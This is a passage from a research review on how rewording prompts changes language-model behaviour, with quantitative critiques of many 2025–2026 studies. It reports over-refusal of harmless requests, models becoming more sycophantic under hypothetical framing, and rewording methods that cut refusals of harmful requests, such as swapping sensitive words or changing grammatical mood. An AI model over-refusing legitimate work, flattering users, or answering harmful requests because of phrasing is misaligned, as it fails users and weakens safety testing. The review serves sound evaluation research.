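*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured changes in refusal more directly. The study tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, five of them from the Qwen3.5 family. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an LLM judge decided only whether each response contained a sentence of refusal. Three different judges agreed almost perfectly when labelling one model's responses.

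Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They chose the word using a signal inside the model. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed the rates by at most 2 points. This control is important because a model had already refused these requests, so some would probably have got an answer on a second try without any edit.

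Some of the edits changed the meaning of the request. Zhang and colleagues asked two models that had not written the synonyms whether each edited request still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the edits and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%, compared with 86% and 97% for the control edits. On the edits that both models accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, so the largest effect shrank by nearly half. No person checked the edits.

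In another experiment, they ranked words separately for each model by how strongly each one pushed the model towards refusal, then replaced the highest-ranked word in each request. Refusals fell by 29 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, which had originally refused 90% of the requests, and by 5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, which had refused 13%, so Llama's refusals fell slightly more in proportion. Replacing the same word with a random harmless synonym produced most of the effect, which suggests that removing the sensitive word matters more than what replaces it.

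The rankings differed between models, with rank correlations to the Qwen3.5-4B ranking of 0.36 to 0.76. A word that often leads to refusals in one model may therefore have little effect in another, so two models can get different over-refusal rates on a test partly because of its word choice.

Adding a word can have an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added a single offensive or sexual word at the end. Refusals were 37 points higher than when a neutral word was added, and in nearly all of them the model treated the extra word as part of the request. This result is harder to interpret because the added word may have changed the prompt's meaning, and a person might also wonder what the user wanted.

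### Harmful requests

A model can refuse fewer harmful requests without giving harmful answers more often, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues changed single words in harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, or by 1 to 10 points on the edits that both checking models accepted. The share of responses that a safety classifier judged harmful rose by at most 4 points.

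#### Grammatical form

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found much larger effects from grammar, using a measure that counts harmful answers directly. They took 100 harmful requests written as commands and had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each one in seven other forms that differed in mood (a question instead of a command, for example), tense or voice. Sixteen open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then answered every version ten times. A request counted as a failure if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

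Each model failed more often with its worst form of wording than with commands. The increase in failure rate ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording, since the larger model had the bigger increase in three of the eight families.

Counting a request as a failure if any of ten answers is harmful makes the effect look larger than it would to someone who asks once. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 10% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For the smaller Gemma-2 2B, which Klerings and colleagues studied in more detail, the worst form raised the failure rate by 60 percentage points on this measure, compared with 24 when the model gave a single answer with greedy decoding.

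Picking the worst of seven forms after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the effect. Klerings and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the requests many times and picking the worst form again each time. The increase remained clear in all 16 models. Errors by the classifier that labelled the answers are also unlikely to explain the increase. The classifier agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 120 responses, and in nine of the ten disagreements it labelled a response as a refusal when the person had labelled it as compliance.

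Klerings and colleagues checked samples of each form for correct grammar, but the versions may not all have asked for exactly the same thing, because a change of mood or tense can alter what counts as a good answer. The test is also small and entirely in English.

Training data probably explains part of the effect. In three open datasets used to train chat models, 59% to 87% of user prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. To test the connection, Klerings and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that differed in their safety examples. The version whose safety examples were all commands failed on 0% of commands and 85% of prompts in its worst other form. With safety examples in mixed forms, the failure rate on that other form fell to 8%, but the rate on commands rose to 23%. The worst rate across all eight forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%.

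#### Paraphrases in many languages

Ordinary paraphrase had much smaller effects in a larger test. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) began with 500 harmful requests from the WildGuard collection and 200 from HarmBench. They turned each request into a template with slots for its specific terms, translated it, and wrote two paraphrases of the template in every language. Filling each template with about five sets of terms gave them hundreds of thousands of prompts, in 44 languages for WildGuard and 60 for HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged unsafe.

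| Model | WildGuard, main wording | WildGuard, paraphrases | HarmBench, main wording | HarmBench, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 11.8 |

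On WildGuard, paraphrases raised the rate for every model. The increase for Olmo-3.1-32B was only 1.9 points, but it appeared in 43 of the 44 languages, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.06 points, which is tiny in absolute terms but no smaller than Olmo's as a proportion of the model's starting rate.

On HarmBench, paraphrases lowered the rate for six of the seven models and left GPT-OSS-20B's almost unchanged. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that request format explains the difference from WildGuard. A HarmBench request is one direct sentence, so a paraphrase mostly repeats it in other words. WildGuard requests are longer and more elaborate, so paraphrasing them can change how they present the subject. If so, the WildGuard increases may come partly from changes that go beyond wording.

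Neuwinger and colleagues also counted, for each request in each language, whether the main wording or the paraphrases had the higher rate of unsafe answers. On HarmBench, the paraphrases had the higher rate more often for four models, including three whose average rate fell under paraphrasing. The average rates are a better guide because the count is biased against the paraphrases. Each main template had two paraphrases, which gave them about ten filled versions to the main template's five, and so more chances to produce a rare unsafe answer.

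Some models gave few unsafe answers because they refused more requests of every kind. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with harmless terms and measured how often each model refused the resulting requests. On the WildGuard templates, GPT-OSS-20B refused 45%, Qwen3.5-27B refused 17% and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 6%. These rates probably overstate how often the models refused harmless requests, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests they checked were harmless.

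### Honesty, sycophancy and choices

Rewording has had weaker or less consistent effects on safety behaviours other than refusal. In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording changes how models behave on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested 14 models with 26 kinds of variation, ranging from typos and layout to tone and framing. They expected more capable models to be less affected, and changes of tone or framing to matter more than surface changes.

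The results supported neither expectation. Effects differed between models and between tests, and a model often gave different responses to the same prompt. Many scores were already close to the top or bottom of the scale, so they had little room to move further in that direction.

The test was also too small to detect modest effects. It had only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and each model answered each variation four times. A result for one model and one variation was therefore based on 8 to 12 answers. The 26 variations and three tests produced 78 average effects, of which about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

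The most consistent effect was that models became more sycophantic when a situation was presented as hypothetical. This was particularly true of less capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' responses also varied more when the prompt changed than when it stayed the same. The pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Rewording may well affect these behaviours differently from model to model, but a change of framing can also change what the best response is.

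*When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable change in choices about what to protect first, and it checked its paraphrases more carefully. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 dilemmas. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, sounded natural and changed the wording substantially. An objection from either judge excluded a rewrite, which left 262. The table shows how often each model chose to protect a person or animal in little danger before an object that was about to be damaged.

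| Model | Original | Paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, but they don't rule out effects of a useful size. Jev's rate, for example, could have fallen by 20 points. The intervals are wide because the 262 dilemmas are variations on only 34 physical situations, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kimi K3's interval excludes an average change of more than about 6 points in either direction. Letting the same model think for longer had a larger effect, lowering its rate on the full set of dilemmas from 16.9% to 5.3%.

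Rewording could still change answers to individual dilemmas without changing the average, but such changes are hard to detect because answers also vary by chance. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each switched between the two choices on more than a third of the dilemmas when they answered the same wording four times.

### What a refusal test in one phrasing shows

A refusal test that uses one phrasing estimates how often a model refuses a kind of request when people phrase it that way. Klerings and colleagues' results for Gemma-2 2B show how much such a test can miss. The table gives refusals per 100 requests, with one answer per request.

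| Requests | Written as commands | Range over the seven other forms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 76 to 98 |
| Harmless but risky-looking | 25 | 8 to 30 |

A tester who used only commands would report that the model refused every harmful request, but in each of the other forms it answered between 2 and 24 of them. The two forms with the most refusals of harmful requests also had the most refusals of harmless ones. In every form, the model refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, by 66 to 82 points. Grammar seems to have affected how readily the model refused more than how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones, much as the order of examples moved GPT-3's cut-off between positive and negative reviews. Testers should therefore use the same phrasings for harmful and harmless requests, or they may mistake an effect of wording for good or bad judgement.

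Even for requests phrased as commands, 100 refusals out of 100 don't prove that the failure rate is zero. A model that answers 3% of such requests would still refuse all 100 about 5% of the time. Testing more commands reduces this uncertainty but doesn't measure how often the model fails on requests phrased in other ways.

Variation across phrasings matters more for unsafe answers than for unnecessary refusals. Someone who gets an unnecessary refusal can usually rephrase the question, so the average over ordinary phrasings is a reasonable measure of over-refusal. Someone making a harmful request can also keep rewording it, and one unsafe answer may be enough.

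The average rate of unsafe answers can be low even when many requests have at least one version that produces one. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsafe answers to the original English WildGuard requests, and its average over all the translated templates was 0.3%. Each request had about 600 versions, which differed in language, wording and specific terms. For 18% of the requests, at least one version produced an unsafe answer. That figure would have been over 80% if the failures had been spread evenly across requests, so they were concentrated in a minority of requests. Results on the original wordings could not be used to identify those requests, because the model had refused them all.

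## Rewording tests in particular applications

Phrasing may matter less when a developer uses a model for one narrow job, such as sorting news stories, than it does on a general benchmark. The model has fewer ways to misread the request, and the developer can write the instructions once and keep them. But narrow jobs often have strict rules about the form of the answer, and a model can give the right answer in the wrong form.

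Scores can vary with the wording of a prompt even when the task is narrow. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested small models on minor jobs within an agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser or a database. It tried four phrasings of the prompt for each of 28 combinations of task and model. Scores on some tasks varied widely, but the verdict on whether a model was good enough did not change. A model qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached a fixed threshold, and on the tasks with widely varying scores, the models missed that threshold under all four phrasings.

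### Right answers in the wrong format

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured format and content separately. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. Each response had to be a JSON object with fields for the category, a passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the item, and a list of three short phrases copied from it. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote one prompt and three rewordings of it, and ran each version three times.

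The table shows the percentage of responses from which a program could extract valid JSON. The last column shows how often a reworded prompt led to the same category as the original, even if the JSON was broken.

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 91–93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 | 94–95 |
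| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 | 83–94 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 | 20–35 |

Two of the rewordings broke most of Qwen's JSON but changed only about 5% of its categories. Chance can't explain the broken JSON, because when the original prompt ran three times, Qwen's output was either valid JSON every time or invalid every time for 98.4% of the stories. Olmo's low agreement on categories has a different cause. It gave the same category in all three runs of the original prompt for only 34% of stories, probably because many of its responses contained no category that the program could find.

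The rewordings may not have been fully equivalent. The original prompt and the second rewording both specify a "valid" JSON object and state that the three phrases must form a list. The first and third rewordings specify only "JSON" and don't include the word "list". Qwen's output broke on those two, and in the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without making them a list. A careful programmer would probably have used a list even without that instruction. The difference in wording doesn't explain Llama's results, since Llama did badly on the second rewording and well on the third.

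Meeting every requirement was much harder than producing readable JSON. No model met them all on more than 58% of stories under any prompt, and Qwen's rate ranged from 0.7% to 58.0%. The experiment limited every response to 150 tokens, which may have broken the JSON of models that wrote a long introduction.

A right answer in the wrong format is still a failure for software that reads the model's output, but the software can detect it immediately and retry or repair the text, whereas a wrong category in valid JSON goes unnoticed. If a test reports only a combined failure rate, a developer can't tell which of these problems a rewording causes. Maiti and Chowdhury found that the models' choices of category were mostly stable, but they did not measure whether those choices were correct.

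### Medical questions

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. Alkaeed reworded the questions in two ways, by replacing medical terms with synonyms and by changing the sentence structure, sometimes along with the terms.

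The measured losses are modest, although the abstract says that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes. The share of valid responses started at 98% to 99%. It fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points with the synonyms and by 4.6 to 5.8 points with the new sentence structures. The medical models were not clearly more or less stable than the general ones.

It is unclear whether these percentages measure correct formatting, correct diagnosis or both. The formula counts "valid" responses, which suggests a check on form, and the main results table has no separate accuracy figure. However, in a worked example about a 72-year-old smoker with a chronic lung disease, a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure on the same measure. With the original prompt, the model names the disease and uses the two specified JSON field names. After the synonym changes, it still names the disease but uses different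 field names. After the structural change, it also gets the diagnosis wrong. Wrong field names would be a nuisance for a hospital's software, but a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient, so a rate that may combine the two is a poor guide to clinical risk.

Some of the substitutions are also doubtful. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", but a stethoscope is the instrument used for auscultation, the act of listening to the body. The program picked replacements by cosine similarity, which can be high for related words with different meanings. A model that changes its answer after such a swap may be responding correctly to the new question.

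### Opinion questions with fixed answers

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers, which removed most of the difficulty with format. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 200 questions on technology, public policy, work and education, and to produce five paraphrases of each. One of the two researchers checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7%. Five models answered at temperature 0.

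These questions have no right answer, so the test measures only whether a model gives the same opinion when a question is reworded. The main measure is the share of a question's paraphrases that get that question's most common answer. It was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower. A score of 90% can still mean that one paraphrase in five gets a different answer on half the questions.

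A model that says "Yes" to nearly everything will also look consistent. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 90% of the original questions and 90% of the paraphrases, and "No" to the rest. If its answers to the two versions were independent, they would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.06/0.18 = 0.33.

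Kappa was 0.67 for Claude and 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for Llama and GPT-3.5. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the low values as greater sensitivity to wording, but lopsided answers could also produce them. If a model nearly always answers "Yes", a few changed answers are enough to give it a low kappa. GPT-3.5 and Llama gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts, as expected if both skewed towards the same answer.

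The published example shows how hard it is to paraphrase an opinion question. The original asks whether higher education should be free for students. One version asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and another asks about public funding of college "for all citizens". Someone who favours grants for poor students could reasonably answer the "fair" version differently from the original. Some of the changed answers may therefore be consistent opinions about different proposals.

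People's answers can also change with the wording, so perfect stability may be too strict a standard. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) compared how people and models responded to altered labelling instructions. People were less affected than the models by typing errors and a reversed order of labels.

### Instructions to agents

An agent can take many steps after it reads a request, so a small misreading at the start may grow. The largest test of this is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo of early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash of 2026, on two benchmarks:

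- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. A program compares the final answer with the correct one.
- **τ-bench** simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks without known errors.

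GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives scores from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82, so a typical agent lost about a sixth of its successes when tasks were reworded. Losses on τ-bench were smaller. The averages in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks, imply a mean τ-bench score of about 0.90. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 on GAIA and 0.87 on τ-bench, where it lost 8 percentage points, or about two tasks out of 26.

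The scores are ratios, so they need careful interpretation. The agent with the lowest score, 0.66, had solved only 12.9% of the original GAIA tasks and lost about 4 percentage points. Another agent scored 0.77 but had solved 68.5% of them, so it lost about 16 points. Capping the scores at 1 also hides any gains, which lowers the average even if rewording has no effect overall.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom each one gives the agent. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same booking change. A GAIA agent that reads a question differently may start a different web search and base every later step on it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the benchmarks also differ in how they score answers. GAIA requires an exact match apart from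 minor differences in format, so some of its losses could be correct answers in the wrong form.

The study doesn't isolate paraphrase either, because the new versions mix rewording with typing errors and abbreviations, and a single score covers all these changes. At least one sample version is also easier than its original. The original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the new version names both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Most of the agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random, so rewording was among the harder conditions in the test.

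*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found a drop of similar size on 20 tasks such as booking a meeting or returning a product. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with moderately altered ones. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. A program checked the final state of the system, so the wording of the agent's reply didn't affect the score. But the effect of paraphrase alone is unknown, because the alterations also added irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the request, and half of all runs included deliberate tool failures.

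*Memento No More* (2025) found that rewording the hints used to coach an agent in answering questions with tools had almost no effect. After Llama 3.1 70B rephrased the hints once, average success across six subject areas was 91.9%, compared with 91.8% before. Success in individual areas changed by up to 2.3 points in either direction. The hints are direct instructions, for example to print the final answer and check its format before ending the task.

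A stable result can also mean that the model is ignoring the instruction. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a robot controlled by the model GR00T N1.7 had to pick up a tool and break blocks of ice. It succeeded 77% of the time with the original instruction, 70% with a paraphrase, and 84% with "The weather is nice today." Each scene had always been paired with the same task in training, so the robot could rely on what it saw. A tester who tried only the paraphrase might have concluded that the robot understood both versions. Testers can easily catch this by adding an instruction that asks for something else.

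### What the sensitive cases have in common

Rewording caused the largest drops in tests that required strict output formats. In the news test, it cut the rate of readable JSON by more than 60 percentage points in two models, even though the categories they assigned mostly stayed the same. Changes in the content of answers were all much smaller, although the studies use different measures, so the comparison is rough.

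Vague requests also seem more sensitive to rewording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Qwen-plus answered all of them, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high, steady scores across variants contained more technical terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". For example, "Validate function parameters" leaves less to interpret than "Check the inputs".

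Scores also varied less on instructions with higher averages, partly because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Some variants also changed the task by adding hedges such as "roughly" or long passages of unrelated background. Xie and colleagues then tested their explanation by having a program add technical terms and explicit directions to requests, which cut the variation in scores by 40.7% on code-writing tasks. This is better evidence than the correlation, but directions to use bullet points or give a step-by-step derivation slightly change what the user asked for.

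The number of variants also matters, because a single paraphrase can reveal a problem but can't do much to rule one out. The hints and the robot's instruction each had one paraphrase, and both looked fairly stable. In the news test, a tester who had tried only the second rewording on Qwen would have seen readable JSON fall from 98.6% to 97.9% and wrongly concluded that wording was unimportant. Trying only the third rewording on Llama would have led to the same mistake.

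### Whose rewordings these are

Programs or language models wrote most of the variants in these studies, and none came from real users. *Say It Another Way* (2025) argues that simple format changes rarely capture the natural variation in how people write, and it had people check its paraphrases. GPT-4o's imitation of a hurried user is closer to real messages than a formal paraphrase, but it is still one model's approximation of how people type. Several samples are also small (20 or 26 agent tasks, 100 medical questions), and many of the models are from 2024 or earlier.

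Logs of real users making the same request in different words would be better evidence, but they are scarce and would be hard to use. Two customers who want a refund usually have different bookings, so their messages differ in more than wording. When one person rephrases a request, often because the first answer was bad, the second attempt tends to add information. A developer could avoid these differences in content by describing the same situation to several people and asking each to write the request independently.

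## Why the same meaning gets different treatment inside a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, so two requests worded differently are different inputs even if they mean the same thing to a reader. Replacing "primarily" with "mainly" may change only one token. Misspelling "core" as "croe" can replace one common token with two fragments that seldom occur together.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, also using the vectors at earlier positions, to produce new vectors called hidden states. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. Two phrasings of the same prompt start as different vectors, so they give the same answer only if the layers remove the difference or if it is too small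 to change the answer.

Nothing in the usual training objective requires this. In the main stage of training, a program adjusts the model to make a huge collection of text more probable, token by token, by minimising

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. Each text adds its own terms to the sum, and no term compares the outputs for two texts that mean the same. Common wordings add many terms and rare ones add few. A model that has learned general patterns will often treat equivalent wordings alike, but only as a by-product. Good prediction can even require treating them differently. On the web, a question full of typing errors probably gets a different style of reply from the same question in a textbook, so a model that ignored the errors would predict the reply less well.

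Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far different prompt edits move the hidden states of 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In most cases typing errors moved them furthest, then changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, then synonyms. Their explanation is that typing errors break words into different tokens, while synonyms leave most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. This fits the results from Brittlebench, where typing errors usually reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. But Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so the order might differ for freer rewriting.

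### Traces of wording in the hidden states

Differences in prompt format are still easy to detect in the last layer. Sclar and colleagues put 1,000 questions from each of 31 tasks into ten formats and recorded LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden state for every prompt. They then trained a classifier to identify the format from each state's values along the 100 directions in which the states varied most. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task.

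With only the top two directions, the classifier identified the prompt format better on some tasks than on others, and the tasks where it did better tended to have a larger spread in accuracy. The correlation was 0.42, or 0.56 with five solved examples in the prompt. Sclar and colleagues call this "highly correlated", which is too strong, because a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in spread. The correlation also doesn't show that separable hidden states cause the spread, since a format that makes the model give every question the same label would probably affect both. Keeping track of the format isn't a fault either, since a model needs this information to continue in the same style.

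Unfamiliar wording might also weaken the model's representation of the content. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with true and false statements in ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers for telling true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

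Haller and colleagues then altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, or by inverting the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered set. A probe trained only on clean text might fail on altered text because it had learned the wrong cue, even if the model still separated true statements from false ones. Retraining the probes largely rules out this explanation.

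Perplexity was the measure of how unfamiliar the text was. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, it closely tracked how rare a statement's phrases were in that data. On simple factual statements, Llama 3.1 8B's AUC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared on all four datasets, but its steepness varied greatly between models. AUC stayed almost flat for Gemma-3 4B and fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model.

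On MMLU, separability fell about as fast for the questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the normal test as for the whole set. A correct answer to the original question therefore did not indicate that the model's representation of the fact was robust to rewording.

But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Translating the statements into French or Spanish lowered the AUC sharply without noticeably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues also tested only artificial changes, not natural paraphrases, and heavy typing noise can remove information that a person would need too. When Cao and colleagues compared fluent paraphrases of the same request, perplexity barely predicted which one a model would handle badly. Unfamiliarity may explain the harm from typing errors better than it explains flips between two ordinary sentences.

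### A bound on the change in output

Liu and Chu also tried to calculate how much rephrasing a prompt can change a model's output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two phrasings at the same layer, and let P(y | h) be the probability that the model gives the right answer, y, from hidden state h.

1. If the two states are close together, the change in log-probability is approximately a slope times a distance: log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀). Here g is the gradient, a vector containing the slope of the log-probability in each dimension.
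2. The product on the right equals ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ, where the double bars mean the length of a vector and θ is the angle between the two vectors.
3. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the change is at most ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between phrasings grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank too little to stop the bound from rising, and the other models showed the same trend. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, so the output can change.

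The output may change much less than the upper bound allows. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 40 apart, the bound on the change in log-probability is 2, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of e², or about 7. But two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would change the log-probability by only 0.04 and the probability by about 4%. Step 1 also holds only for small differences, so the true change could exceed the bound when the states are far apart.

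The evidence that models push prompts apart relies on distances measured on different scales. Liu and Chu compare the language model with an image classifier, whose layers mostly drew pictures of the same class together. They first scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 between hidden states can't be on that scale. Hidden states also tend to get longer in later layers, which can increase the distance between them even if their directions become more similar. A fairer test would compare the distance between two phrasings of one question with the distance between two different questions.

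Within each model family, the models with higher bounds also switched more often between right and wrong answers when the template changed. This supports the theory a little, but each family had only two or three models.

#### Templates and questions

In another analysis, Liu and Chu combined 500 questions from each dataset with 12 templates and looked at logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In every model except the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variance in logits than the question did.

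This doesn't mean that the template matters more than the question for accuracy. If one template gives options A to D logits of 10, 8, 7 and 6, and another gives them 14, 12, 11 and 10, the relative probabilities of the four options are the same, but the analysis would still count the whole increase as an effect of the template. Some such increases are likely, because some templates end with "Answer:" while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less natural continuation.

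### Changing the hidden states directly

Correlations can't show whether a difference in the hidden states causes a difference in the output. Researchers can test this by changing a hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

Liu and Chu ran a model on one phrasing and, at a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from another phrasing. In Qwen1.5-4B, without the replacement, the log-probabilities of the right answer under the two phrasings differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

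Some of this convergence is built into the method, since the second half of the run starts from a state copied from the other phrasing. The experiment shows that phrasing affects the output through these states, as it almost has to, but not that the distance between the states causes the effect. Copying a state removes every difference at once, so the cause could instead be a small part of the difference that points in a harmful direction.

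Klerings and colleagues used a probe to check whether models could still recognise harmful requests in different grammatical forms. The probe was trained on commands and was about 70% accurate on both commands and other forms. That is modest, since guessing gives 50%, but accuracy didn't fall on the forms that models refused less often. Unlike in Haller and colleagues' tests, the representation of the content seemed stable here, and the models' use of it changed.

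They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable property. In Gemma-2 2B they found a feature that was more active for commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful non-command request it had previously answered. Strengthening random features caused refusals only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also turned about half of the model's answers to harmless but risky-looking requests into refusals, so grammar and content both seem to affect whether the model refuses.

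This is good evidence that a signal related to grammar can cause refusals. It is weaker evidence about how much that signal accounts for the effect of ordinary rewording, because Klerings and colleagues chose a strength that would make the model refuse, and real changes of wording may move the feature less.

A study of medical images came closer to measuring that share. *PSF-Med* (2026) collected 158 cases in which the model MedGemma 4B changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray after the question was paraphrased. One feature often changed greatly between the two versions. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one example, resetting this feature undid 28% of the shift between "yes" and "no", compared with 8% for control features, so most of the shift must have had other causes. The feature responds to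 whether a question asks if a finding is present or if it can be ruled out. Switching between these can reverse the correct answer, and the automatic similarity score used to select the cases might miss this.

Paraphrase variance may have no single mechanism. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five versions of a counting instruction, for which the correct answer was 10. The model answered 14 to one, 8 to two and 10 to the other two. With the original wording, the hidden state entering a late layer corresponded to 10, but the model answered 14. With one of the rewordings that produced the correct answer, the hidden state at the same point corresponded to 8, but the model answered 10.

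Changing the order of two names can alter how a model reaches the same answer. GPT-2 Small can complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and it can do the same when the sentence begins "John and Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that the model uses different groups of internal components for such templates. One component had the same general role in both but received very different input signals. If a model uses different components for different phrasings, it can fail on one phrasing and still answer another correctly.

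### Training models to ignore phrasing

Retraining can show whether the training data causes sensitivity, provided that the runs differ only in their data. Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of the safety examples. Their experiment is evidence that training data is a cause, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

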